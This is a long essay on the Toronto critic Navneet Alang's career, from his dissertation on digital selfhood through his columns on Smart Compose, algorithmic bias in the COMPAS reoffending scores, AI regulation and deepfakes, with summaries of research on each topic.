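# Navneet Alang: a Toronto critic's path from literature to writing about AI

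## Education, outlets and career

Navneet Alang is a Toronto columnist, essayist and editor who writes about technology, culture, food and identity. He trained as a literary scholar. He had been writing about phones, social networks and streaming services for more than a decade when The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, published his long essay on artificial intelligence, "AI Is a False God", in 2024.

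All his degrees are from York University in Toronto. The university's alumni profile, *Navneet Alang*, lists undergraduate studies in English and education completed in 2001, an MA in English in 2003 and a PhD in English in 2016. His dissertation is dated December 2015, and he thanks his family in the acknowledgements for pushing him to "get the sodding thing done." He had started in journalism before he finished the doctorate, and was publishing essays by 2012.

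### The holographic self

In his dissertation, *The Holographic Self*, Alang (2015) asked how the internet had changed the way novelists write about a person developing a self. He chose coming-of-age stories because they follow that development to an ending, which tends to reveal what the author thinks a self is.

Alang opens with the science-fiction film *Oblivion* (2013), whose hero, Jack Harper, turns out to be one of many clones. Clone 49 appears to die defeating the aliens, and clone 52 takes his place in the romance. Alang thinks asking which Jack Harper is real misses the point, because the character exists across all the copies. He sees a similar situation in people who conduct much of their social life through profiles and avatars.

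Alang uses the term "holographic self" for a person understood as a body together with its public digital representations. A single representation, such as a game avatar or a social-network profile, is a "hologram". He has in mind the *Star Wars* scene in which Princess Leia delivers a message as a projection. The projection occupies space in front of the recipient and represents Leia while she is elsewhere, but it shows only part of her and lasts only while it is being projected. Similarly, other people interact with a profile and judge it while its owner is doing something else.

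Alang acknowledges that this is less new than the vocabulary makes it sound. René Descartes had already pretended in writing that he had no body and watched himself pretending, which makes two selves, one observing and one observed. According to Alang, the internet adds a lasting public place for the second self, where strangers can reach it and it has real effects. He calls this a difference of degree. Someone in a coffee shop can talk to a friend and, in the same minute, be several other versions of herself on her phone.

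The idea revises one from the theorist Donna Haraway. Her "Cyborg Manifesto" presented the cyborg, part organism and part machine, as an ironic myth of a creature that would not fit inherited categories such as gender. Alang keeps that ambition, but Haraway was writing before the networked era, and her cyborg still has a body, whereas a profile represents a body from outside it. He also doubts that getting outside the body is enough to free anyone, remarking that "the non-bodily is now to be found on Facebook."

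Alang uses two models of how the body and its holograms relate. In one, the hologram serves a fantasy. He draws here on the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, mostly by way of the scholar André Nusselder. In Lacan's account, an infant looking in a mirror sees a more complete self than the one it feels itself to be. An online persona can do the same for an adult by giving visible shape to the "ego-ideal", the self one would like to be. In the other model, which Alang takes from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the media theorist Alexander Galloway, the self is the movement among many versions, none of them the original, with no central body reaching for an ideal. This model has a darker side, because a person who exists as scattered data points is easy for companies and governments to watch and sort. Alang says he began with a polemic for the fantasy model and added the other as the project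 and the internet changed.

Alang bases the argument on three novels. In Gautam Malkani's *Londonstani* (2006), Jas spends his time with a group of young South Asian men in London, and for most of the book the reader takes him for one of them, but he is white and his name is Jason. Because readers have only the words to go on, Malkani can use slang to make them imagine a body that Jas turns out not to have. Alang treats that voice as a hologram that Jas uses to become somebody and then drops. He compares the book with Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, in which the portrait also lets Dorian behave in ways his face does not show. Dorian comes to ruin, while Jas more or less gets what he wants. Alang attributes the difference to history, since Malkani's readers knew of a real place where people live as text. He also acknowledges that Jas can choose an identity because he is white.

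Hari Kunzru's *Transmission* marks the shift from one model to the other. Its protagonist, Arjun, thinks of the world and other people as something like software. A public image of him spreads until it matters more than he does, and by the closing pages he has disappeared and survives only in other people's accounts. Alang reads this as a wish to escape the body altogether, along with the policing that a brown body attracts. He compares Arjun with Charlotte Brontë's Jane Eyre, who can also imagine other lives for herself at windows and in mirrors but has to settle for an ending her society allows.

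Teju Cole's *Open City* shows a problem with escaping into new versions of oneself. Julius, the narrator, is a thoughtful psychiatrist who walks around New York and invites the reader to like him. Late in the book, a woman named Moji tells him that he raped her years before. She asks him to say something, but he says nothing, and the narration moves on to books, a computer, a corkboard and tram tracks. Alang thinks this shift is the point, because if a self is only a passage between versions, no version has to answer for what another did. He means it as a criticism when he calls Julius a "digital-era self par excellence".

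That is a large claim to base on three novels, and the internet hardly appears in two of them. Alang grants that it would be futile to look for a clear causal link between digital technology and Cole's *Open City*. He writes instead of a digital "logic", which makes the thesis harder to refute without giving much more reason to believe it. Assumed identities and unreliable narrators are as old as the novel. I think most sceptics would agree that his reading of *Open City* is the strongest, because the moral problem it describes doesn't depend on where the scattered self came from. Alang is also careful about race. All three books express a wish to escape a fixed identity, but he says explicitly that the internet doesn't make this possible, and he cites the scholar Lisa Nakamura on how online life often makes matters worse.

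### Magazines, columns and teaching

The biography on Hazlitt's *Navneet Alang* page includes the joke that his PhD was "really just about Twitter". Hazlitt is an online magazine owned by Penguin Random House, and Alang was a regular contributor. In the thesis, Twitter comes up as a passing example, such as when Alang notes that people call it a town square or that Cole has written fiction on it. The library's record of the thesis, Alang (2016), *The Holographic Self*, lists keywords from "Online identity" to "Diaspora", but not Twitter. Still, the joke is close enough as a description of what interested him, because Twitter is a place where people present a version of themselves to strangers.

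His Hazlitt titles express the same interest more plainly, as in "The Year in Avatars", from the magazine's review of 2016, and "Cheese Sandwiches and Other Tidbits of the Self". An early essay there was about literature and data. He also wrote for Hazlitt about video-game aesthetics, and about food television and what it might mean to an immigrant. In 2017 he wrote for the New Republic about bias in technology.

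Alang wrote regularly about technology for The Week, and the *Navneet Alang* page on LowestRates.ca, a commercial site, calls him the magazine's technology columnist. The Week's own *Navneet Alang* page lists his columns without dates, but one marks ten years since the launch of the iPad and the newest concern the coronavirus, so the list ends in 2020. He complained about calendar apps, predicted that the foldable phone would flop and, according to The Week, wrote that surveillance devices such as "smart" doorbells were making gentrification worse. He was not simply against technology. One headline reads "Technology did more good than harm this decade", and early in the pandemic he argued that fighting the virus did not have to mean giving up on privacy. Editors often write headlines, so they are weak evidence of his views, but a reader who knows only his AI essay could easily think him more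 of a scold than he is.

Food is his other long-running subject. His essay "Stewed Awakening: Alison Roman, Bon Appétit, and the Global Pantry Problem" ran on the food site Eater, and Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2020) listed it under 21 May. Roman, a cookbook author and New York Times columnist, had a popular chickpea, coconut milk and turmeric recipe that fans called "the stew". Some people, including South Asians, asked why it had taken a white cook to make such a curry-like dish famous. Roman denied that it was a curry and said she had no culture. In an interview about the essay, WNYC Studios' *The Milkshake Duck-ing of Bon Appetit* (2020), Alang allowed that she may only have been trying not to offend anyone. But he thought she had overlooked how a white majority tends to treat itself as the default, so that whatever has no label "just ends up being White".

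Besides Roman, the essay discussed the New York Times's collections of Vietnamese and Mexican recipes. In the passage that Nieman Lab quoted, Alang found that every byline in them appeared to belong to a white writer. Within weeks, Adam Rapoport resigned as editor of Bon Appétit amid accusations of racism at the magazine. Alang, who had been a fan of the magazine's videos, told WNYC Studios that he wanted the mainstream to include people who know what he knows, as well as people who look like him.

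He returned to the subject in *The Movable Feast*, published by Columbia Journalism Review on 7 October 2021, about food publications that were rewriting old recipes to add credit and context and to remove racist language. Bret Stephens, a conservative columnist, objected that this meant falsifying an archive to suit present taste. Alang answers that the web was never that kind of archive, because its pages change and disappear anyway, and that power has always shaped what traditional archives keep. The essay also describes how Tom Redman, a Toronto developer, launched a site that stripped published recipes of their authors' stories and left only ingredients and steps, then took it down within hours when critics accused him of erasing people's cultures. Alang concedes that a recipe is partly "just data" and that a cook can use it as nothing more. But he argues that the instructions come out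 of the culture, so a reader who discards the story loses some of what the recipe records. Longreads, a site whose editors recommend long articles, listed both food essays.

The same year, The Walrus published his piece on dashboard cameras. The Local, a non-profit Toronto magazine, lists two pieces on its *Navneet Alang* page: a profile of the city councillor Josh Matlow, and an essay on why the suburb where Alang's parents live, though empty and monotonous, turned out to be the ideal place to sit out a pandemic.

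There is a specific article to cite for each of those outlets. His biographies also list the Globe and Mail, The Atlantic, New York Magazine and Bon Appétit, without naming the articles. Such lists are usually accurate, but they don't show how much he wrote for each outlet or on what subjects.

By 2021, the note under his Columbia Journalism Review essay described him as a writer and lecturer. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Dr. Navneet Alang* page lists him as a contract lecturer teaching Critical and Opinion Writing in the fall of 2024 and as a contributing columnist for the Toronto Star. York University's page lists him as a Team Editor at the Star. The two biographies match almost word for word, including a misplaced comma, and differ mainly in the Star job, so one is probably an update of the other. Presumably he moved from columnist to editor, but York's page has no date to confirm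 this.

### From algorithms to language models

In Alang's columns, "algorithm" usually means software that ranks, recommends or makes decisions, such as the program that picks the next video on YouTube. More broadly, the word means any set of rules a computer follows.

Programmers can write such rules by hand. In machine learning, they have software find patterns in examples instead of writing every rule themselves. To build a spam filter this way, they collect thousands of emails that people have already marked as spam or not spam, and a training program adjusts the filter's internal numbers until its guesses mostly match the marks. These emails are the training data. If the people who marked them were careless or prejudiced, the filter will tend to repeat their mistakes, and the mistakes won't appear in any written rule.

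A large language model is a machine-learning system that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. During training, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to make the right answer slightly likelier. This process repeats an enormous number of times. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. Further training turns such a model into an assistant that answers questions. ChatGPT, the best-known example, came out in November 2022. Alang's essays and columns of the 2010s predate ChatGPT, while "AI Is a False God", which the Guardian also published in its own edition, came out about a year and a half after it.

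## Can a machine read or write? Essays of 2012 and 2019

### Literature as data

Ten years before ChatGPT, critics who worried about computers and literature worried mostly about machines that read. Scholars in the digital humanities, which applies computing to subjects such as literature and history, were running programs over large collections of digitised books to find patterns that nobody could see by reading the books one at a time. They call this distant reading. In October 2012 the Canadian critic Stephen Marche attacked the field in a Los Angeles Review of Books essay, "Literature Is Not Data: Against Digital Humanities".

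Marche thought the problem was one of principle. "Literature is the opposite of data," he wrote, a line that *In Defense of Data* (Syme and Selisker, 2012) quotes in reply to him. A program that counts words across thousands of novels has to treat Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* like any other novel, ignoring taste and the history of how readers received it. Marche also argued that literature is too incomplete to make a proper data set. Many works have disappeared, others survive in conflicting versions (he gave Shakespeare as the example), and their meaning stays unsettled. He thought baseball statistics and case law were different because someone could in principle collect all of them. He even called algorithms "inherently fascistic", because they seem unstoppable and work perfectly until they fail.

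Alang (2012), in *Literature is Not Data! But Data is a Way to Read*, answered Marche in Hazlitt on 7 November. He agrees that literature is not data, calling this a "reasonable, almost tautological" view, and he thinks Marche makes valid points about algorithms and the history of the book. He also thinks fears of a technocracy led by Google have some basis, because economic forces try to extract value from new forms, often to everyone's detriment. But he denies that digital humanists are trying to find a book's literary value by turning it into data, and says Marche is "railing against something that isn't actually happening."

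He refers readers for details to Scott Selisker, an English professor at the University of Arizona, whose reply had appeared two days earlier. Selisker lists some of the questions these scholars use computers to study, such as why eighteenth-century novels have longer titles than nineteenth-century ones, and whether the timing of the change suggests a cause in the book market. According to Selisker, nobody is asking a computer what literature means. He adds that Marche's only example of the research was a paper by computer scientists.

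Alang's example is mirrors in English novels after the arrival of psychoanalysis. A program could count them, and a rise would be worth knowing about, but a critic would still have to read the novels to learn what purpose the mirrors serve.

Alang is more interested in an assumption he finds behind Marche's essay and many others, that a new technology replaces the culture it builds on. He calls this the "discourse of displacement". By this logic, ebooks will replace print books and video games will replace playgrounds. Alang replies that several approaches to art can exist at once, and that the tension between them keeps literature relevant to each generation. Marche had objected that "literature is never finished". Alang agrees but uses this against him, arguing that if a book's meaning keeps changing, treating it as data won't settle its meaning for good.

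Holger Syme, a theatre historian at the University of Toronto, disputes Marche's facts more sharply. He says no data set is complete, not even baseball's, which lacks detailed pitching data for older players. Scholars have plenty of versions of *Hamlet* but lack the records of printing, performance and censorship that would explain how those versions came about. Syme sees this as a historian's problem that has little to do with the mystery of language. He also welcomes the loss of taste that Marche regrets, because he thinks a literary history that follows taste is "written by the winners".

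I find Alang persuasive about interpretation and less so about institutions. Counting mirrors doesn't stop anyone from loving Woolf, but scholars who read in different ways also compete for jobs, grants and students' time, and he offers little evidence that quantitative reading won't crowd out the rest. He also uses the newspaper as an example of misplaced worry, which is awkward because websites did take much of its advertising. Anderson (2012), in *Anxiety and Algorithms*, raises another difficulty, which Alang's essay doesn't answer. He thinks Marche's real target was the algorithmic era as a whole, and that the trouble starts when people need to read the algorithms themselves, which few besides mathematicians and computer scientists can do.

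The dispute over method resumed in 2019, when Nan Z. Da published "The Computational Case Against Computational Literary Studies" in *Critical Inquiry*. The literary scholar Martin Eve, whose work she discussed, reports in *digital ways of looking* (2019) that her criticism of him was mild because he had used only the statistics he needed. By then Alang was writing about software that supplies words. This differs from software that counts them, since counting the mirrors in a novel doesn't change the novel.

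### The Smart Compose column

Smart Compose guesses the next few words of a message, and the user presses the tab key to accept them. Google launched it in Gmail in May 2018 and later announced plans to add it to Google Docs, its word processor. In *Google wants to finish your sentences. That's a problem*, a 2019 essay in The Week, Alang says the tool depresses him more because it is good than because it is bad. "I use it constantly," he writes. In dull emails about appointments, it tends to offer exactly what he needs.

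Alang gives the example of a user who types "looking" and gets the suggestion "forward to it". He describes machine learning as taking what already exists and suggesting it back, which is a fair description of Smart Compose. *In Other Words* (Chokshi, 2021), a critical study of the product, quotes Google's claim that the system had memorised "only common phrases used by multiple users around the world". Smart Compose was therefore unlikely to suggest an odd or private phrase.

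An example with invented numbers shows how this could change what people write. Suppose that of every 100 people who type "looking", 60 were going to write "forward to it" and 40 had something else in mind. All 100 see the same suggestion. If a quarter of the 40 settle for it and press tab, 70 messages now contain the phrase. If Google then trains the next version on those messages, the phrase looks more common than before, and another round at the same rate raises the number to about 78. Alang worries about this kind of feedback loop.

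He borrows his terms for it from the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who wrote about two competing pressures on language. Centripetal forces, which Alang identifies with structures of power, pull language towards one standard, while centrifugal forces, such as folk culture and marginalised voices, make it more diverse. Alang sees both at work online. Forums develop their own vocabularies, and the linguist Gretchen McCullough credits the web with inventions such as "it me". But "woke" passed from African American speech into general use and lost its specific meaning, and his relatives in India now use the same slang he does. He counts algorithms as a centripetal force because their feedback loops lead them to suggest phrasing that other people already use.

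The argument also depends on the program giving everyone the same suggestion, because learning from existing writing doesn't by itself make writing more uniform. In the example, the program learned from existing messages and showed everybody the single most likely phrase. Suppose it had instead offered "forward to it" 60% of the time and other phrases 40% of the time, and people had accepted unwanted suggestions at the same rate. Then as many writers would have switched away from the phrase as switched to it, and its share would have stayed at 60%.

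Alang finds it hard to say seriously that a single feature will fundamentally change language, and he describes algorithms as a force that people can go along with or resist. Google's own figures support his caution. The company boasted that Smart Compose saved users two billion characters of typing a week, which Chokshi divides by Gmail's 1.5 billion users to get fewer than two characters each. She thinks debates about a tool's effects take its design for granted, and she cares more that Google collects people's words and profits from them.

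### Does writing with AI become more alike?

At least in experiments, people who create with AI mostly produce less diverse work. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimates the loss of diversity at 0.86 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 1.33. That is a large effect, but it comes from only six measurements and 1,017 participants.

Researchers usually measure likeness by using a program to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning and style. They then calculate how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

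*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) came closest to testing Smart Compose. In the study, 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short pieces in English, including an email asking a boss for leave. Sixty-five of them saw grey suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Pieces also became more alike within each country, but by less. The researchers then trained a simple program to identify a writer's country from the email alone. It was right for 82.9% of emails written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

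The Indian writers moved towards the American style more than the Americans moved towards theirs. But suggestions also led the Indian writers to use a wider range of words, matching the Americans' range, so converging on a common style can widen an individual's vocabulary. By contrast, *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) reports that people's email replies on phones had slightly less varied wording when they used AI.

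Agarwal and colleagues treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent observations, although only 118 people wrote the essays, so they probably overstated the statistical significance of their results. Jo and Raghavan (2026) corrected for this problem in two experiments in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. They had 200 people write a short story and 400 write a pitch for a digital camera, half of them with a chatbot. Texts by chatbot users were still significantly more alike in 19 of 28 embedding comparisons.

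In the same experiments, Jo and Raghavan promised some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. Among chatbot users writing pitches, those offered the originality bonus produced more varied work on six of seven measures, though it was still less varied than the work of people writing alone. The difference wasn't significant for stories. The writers rewarded for originality kept using the chatbot but copied less from it. So Alang is partly right that people can choose, but few have much reason to be original in an email about a meeting.

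In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a chatbot. Heavy users' essays clustered together and were about 69% more likely to stay neutral than unaided ones, while light users' essays resembled those of people writing alone. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with weaker opinions may have used it more. To avoid this problem, the researchers also had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small changes in many directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in one direction, and the shift remained when they were asked only to fix grammar.

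Two other experiments suggest that whether AI makes people's writing more alike depends largely on whether everyone gets the same answer. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, AI plot ideas that all came from identical prompts made people's stories about 9 to 11% more similar. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) revisited that experiment using 300 plots that a model invented in the voices of ten different personas. People who received these plots wrote stories at least as varied as those of people writing without AI, as the arithmetic of "looking" would predict.

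*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analysed essays by 247 people. The similarity of their ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two assistants in different roles. The differences are small, and the one between one assistant and two narrowly missed statistical significance. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

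How much AI reduces variety also depends on what it contributes. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as watching a terrible film. Metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them. When people invented their own and AI only helped explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as unaided ones, but the metaphors and explanations together still became more alike in style. Smart Compose suggests phrasing, which in this study became less varied even when people supplied the metaphors.

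Bakhtin would have recognised another of their results, that AI ideas made the metaphors of both native and non-native English speakers more uniform. Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied. With AI ideas, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the groups, although a direct test of whether the gap had shrunk was inconclusive. Independent raters nevertheless found the metaphors written with AI ideas more fitting on average. A writer can therefore gain from a tool that makes everyone's writing more alike, which is roughly Alang's position with Smart Compose.

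None of these researchers tested the loop itself, because none retrained a model on what the participants wrote. Alang said in his column for The Week that people had too many places to express themselves for Google alone to ruin language, but the scale of AI writing has grown since then. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that the complexity of online writing became markedly less varied after ChatGPT's launch, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. By the end of 2025, about nine in ten biomedical papers showed signs of AI writing or editing, according to *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026).

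## Bias, regulation and deepfakes: articles of 2017 and 2019

Alang complained that Smart Compose learns what people already write and repeats it to them. He had made a similar argument about prejudice in 2017, in the New Republic article *Turns Out Algorithms Are Racist*.

### Software that makes decisions

The article opens with image-recognition software that associated kitchens and cleaning with women, and sport with men. The result disturbed the developers, but Alang thinks they shouldn't have been so surprised. They had trained the program on many thousands of photographs. Too many of the people in the kitchen pictures were women, and the program learned that pattern along with the others.

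For the present, Alang writes, AI mostly means complex software "used to make decisions or carry out tasks", such as approving credit, predicting what shoppers will buy or driving a car. He wants readers to picture this decision-making software instead of robots with personalities. Doing so makes it easier to see how much AI people already live with. He says that Amazon uses AI to steer customers towards higher-priced products from preferred partners, and that lending programs may offer Black or Latino applicants higher interest rates. Even the designers of such software can't always explain its output, yet people tend to regard it as objective, and Alang fears that they will simply obey it.

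He also compares AI to an extremely complicated set of "if this, then that" statements. The comparison obscures his best point, because the system associated women with kitchens without anyone writing a rule that it should. He concludes that such systems will reproduce existing inequalities unless their designers deliberately counteract them.

Alang turns for remedies to AI Now, a New York research initiative led by Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker. Its annual report recommended a wider range of training data, and Alang gives the examples of photos of men doing the dishes and of two women getting married. It also recommended checking systems for fairness and harm while they are in use, and hiring a more diverse group of people to build them. Alang expects resistance, because he thinks many technology workers have a blind faith in meritocracy.

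More varied photographs could plausibly fix the kitchen problem, but they help less when the data accurately record an unequal society. Crawford raised this difficulty in an interview with Nautilus, saying that an employer can tell a human operator to remember that data represent human history and asking how anyone could train a machine to do that.

Alang is impatient with more dramatic fears about AI and would rather readers worried about its use in credit checks and courts. Headlines that year reported that Facebook had shut down an experiment because two chatbots "invented their own language". According to Alang, the bots had drifted into a shorthand that most humans couldn't follow, and Facebook stopped the program because it was no longer useful.

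### The reoffending scores

In his most serious example, which is one sentence long, he writes that justice systems used AI to predict who would reoffend, and that the software incorrectly marked Black defendants as more likely to be future criminals.

The claim comes from an investigation by ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, into COMPAS, a commercial program made by a company called Northpointe. COMPAS gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, reporters obtained the scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked whether police arrested them for a new offence within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". Their main comparison gave these results:

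| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who were not rearrested were therefore almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk rating. Alang's sentence summarizes that finding fairly but leaves out Northpointe's 2016 reply. Northpointe pointed to the last row of the table, which shows that about six in ten people with a higher-risk rating are rearrested, whatever their race. A judge can therefore interpret the rating in much the same way for any defendant. The statistician Andrew Gelman told PropPublica, in effect, that both sides had a point, because the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective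 but biased from the defendant's.

No adjustment to the software could have satisfied everyone. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an equation:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The false positive rate is the share of people not rearrested whom the program flags as higher risk. In the equation, p is the share of the group that police rearrest, v is the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and m is the share of rearrested people whom the program does not flag.

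In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 people each, and 50 are rearrested in the first and 40 in the second. In both groups, the program catches 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of its flags are right. In the first group, it flags 30 people correctly and 20 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 50 people who were not rearrested. In the second, it flags 24 correctly and 16 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 27% of the 60 who were not rearrested. The program is equally reliable for both groups in the sense Northpointe cared about, but it makes more of the mistakes ProPublica cared about in the first group. Its makers could even out those mistakes by setting a different cutoff for each race, but then the same rating would mean different things for defendants of different races.

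Some critics thought ProPublica had set its cutoff too low, but Chouldechova found that the imbalance remained at a higher cutoff. A bigger problem is that ProPublica assembled its two-year data wrongly. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive rates, so the comparison of 45% with 23% still holds, but the percentages in the first and last rows of the table are probably too high.

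The arithmetic explains the gap but doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that nobody has reliable figures on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups will reproduce that difference, however much arrest data it uses.

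Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimated the effect of race on the scores. They compared otherwise similar people using three methods and found that Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher. COMPAS doesn't use race as an input, as *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes, so any such effect must come through other information, and the size of the estimate depends on how well the researchers accounted for other differences between defendants. They also report that common prediction models make the bias in the data worse. If they are right, Alang's statement that AI "will always reflect its input" understates the problem.

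The dispute complicates the advice he took from AI Now to check systems for fairness, because whoever checks them must first decide which mistakes matter most. Adding more tests doesn't remove that choice. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, although a model can come closer to fairness by giving up some predictive power.

### An algorithm czar

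By April 2019 Alang had moved from advising designers to calling for government regulation. *Algorithms have gotten out of control. It's time to regulate them* (Alang, 2019), a column that a blog reposted with the date 3 April, starts with McDonald's, which had just bought the AI firm Dynamic Yield to analyse customers' habits and sell them more food. Alang writes that a new era has begun when "a hamburger shack" is using algorithms this way.

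He proposes an "algorithm czar", a person or department whose only job would be to regulate how organisations use algorithms, by setting the rules and overseeing their enforcement. Alang thinks this may be more useful than regulating the big technology companies, as Senator Elizabeth Warren and others wanted. Employers use algorithms to sort job applicants, lenders use them to check credit, and courts use them to predict reoffending. Most of these organisations aren't technology companies, so rules written for Google and Facebook wouldn't cover them. He suggests that facial recognition and data tracking may also need their own rules.

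In 2017 he had mostly written about software replicating bias, but here he says that algorithms can "exacerbate or replicate" it, which is closer to what Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found.

Others had similar ideas around the same time. The mathematician Hannah Fry told Nautilus that algorithms needed something like the FDA, the American agency that approves medicines. Bloomberg Opinion's *Yes, Government Should Regulate Automated Decision-Making* supported the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill from Democrats in Congress.

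The case for regulating uses is strong for hiring and credit, where the harm is similar whichever company wrote the software. It is weaker for one of Alang's own examples, a Bloomberg report that YouTube had long suppressed employees' concerns about false and bigoted videos in favour of the system that recommends what to watch next. The problem there was what managers wanted from the system. A czar could set rules for recommendations, but a company with YouTube's reach and incentives would still have strong reasons to work around them. Alang presents the two approaches as alternatives and doesn't explain why a government couldn't do both.

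The European Union's AI Act is the closest large-scale equivalent to his proposal. It sorts AI systems mainly by use, and its high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some predictions of offending. Companies and public bodies that build or use such systems must manage risks, check their data and keep humans in charge. Placing duties on organisations in this way is probably the only way to regulate uses. National authorities share enforcement with an AI Office in Brussels, so there is no single czar.

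The part of the AI Act that covers Alang's examples doesn't apply yet. In June 2026 the EU agreed to simplify the Act, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as help for companies that leaves the law's main provisions in place. The changes delayed the deadline for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only gained time.

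Canada, where Alang lives, has moved more in the direction he argued against. Ridder (2026) reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* that Bill C-34, which the government introduced in the House of Commons on 10 June 2026, would require AI chatbot companies to act responsibly. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, an advocate in Ridder's story, said the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on the details. A duty on chatbot companies wouldn't cover a bank's lending software or an employer's hiring filter. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies* that the government also introduced a privacy bill that month.

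### Deepfakes and the Rob Ford video

Deepfakes are videos or recordings in which software makes people appear to say or do things they never did. In The Week's *Why 'deepfakes' aren't the problem* (2019), Alang describes one in which Mark Zuckerberg boasts about controlling stolen data. The artists Bill Posters and Daniel Howe made it for an exhibition. At about the same time, Facebook refused to remove a doctored video that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi seem to speak slowly and slur her words.

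Alang thinks the panic over deepfake videos is partly misplaced. People have long known about photo editing and camera trickery, and they learn to look more critically as each new technique appears. He also argues that a shared view of reality has never rested on evidence alone, and gives feminism and criticism of colonialism as examples. The evidence for both was there all along, he says, but people had to change how they related to it.

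But he doesn't conclude that deepfakes are harmless. In the early 2010s, news broke of a video that showed Rob Ford, then mayor of Toronto, smoking crack. Two reporters who had seen Ford up close hundreds of times had watched it, yet some people immediately suggested that it might have been doctored. It was hardly plausible that a random person could have faked a convincing video of the mayor, but in Alang's view, Ford's supporters needed only "plausible deniability". Someone could in theory manipulate a video, so anyone who already liked Ford had grounds to reject this one.

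The example supports Alang's point that doubt doesn't require a forgery. It also shows that such doubt can have limits. Ford admitted in November 2013, about six months after the first reports, that he had smoked crack, and the possibility of a fake no longer helped him.

Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such denials the "liar's dividend" in 2019. Grohmann, Halle and Appel tested it in an online experiment in early 2024, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026). They showed 182 German speakers, mostly students, a real video of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, and told them that the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or claimed that the video was a deepfake.

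Both politicians were rated as more able leaders after falsely claiming the video was a deepfake than after apologizing. On a seven-point scale, one scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other scored 4.07 and 3.01. People who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. But the claim didn't measurably lower their trust in the media, so the experiment offers little support for Alang's larger fear about shared reality.

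Apologizing also means admitting to being drunk at work, so the admission may explain some of the difference. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician said nothing. They attribute only about a sixth of the lie's advantage to the belief that the video was fake. Earlier experiments with American participants did compare deepfake claims with silence. The claims mostly failed against video, although similar denials worked against written reports.

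One result fits Alang's argument especially well. Participants doubted real videos even after reading an apology in which the politician shown acknowledged the footage. On average, they were almost exactly undecided about whether one video had been manipulated, and leaned only slightly towards thinking the other was genuine. The survey may have encouraged this doubt by defining deepfakes before asking about them. The experiment couldn't test the partisan side of Alang's argument, because the participants didn't know the politicians and couldn't vote for them.

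Alang ends the column by blaming digital media more broadly. He writes that people can now form communities around their own versions of events, and that deepfakes may not challenge our reality because "there's not that much left to be challenged". He returns to both bias and the instability of truth in his 2024 essay.

Audiences outside the laboratory can be harder to persuade. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines reactions to the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol, who said in July 2023 that opponents had used AI to fake footage of him. Many people who replied told him to stand by his words or brought up his poor reputation. A few found his story implausible because they thought he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake footage of him.

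## "AI Is a False God": the 2024 essay

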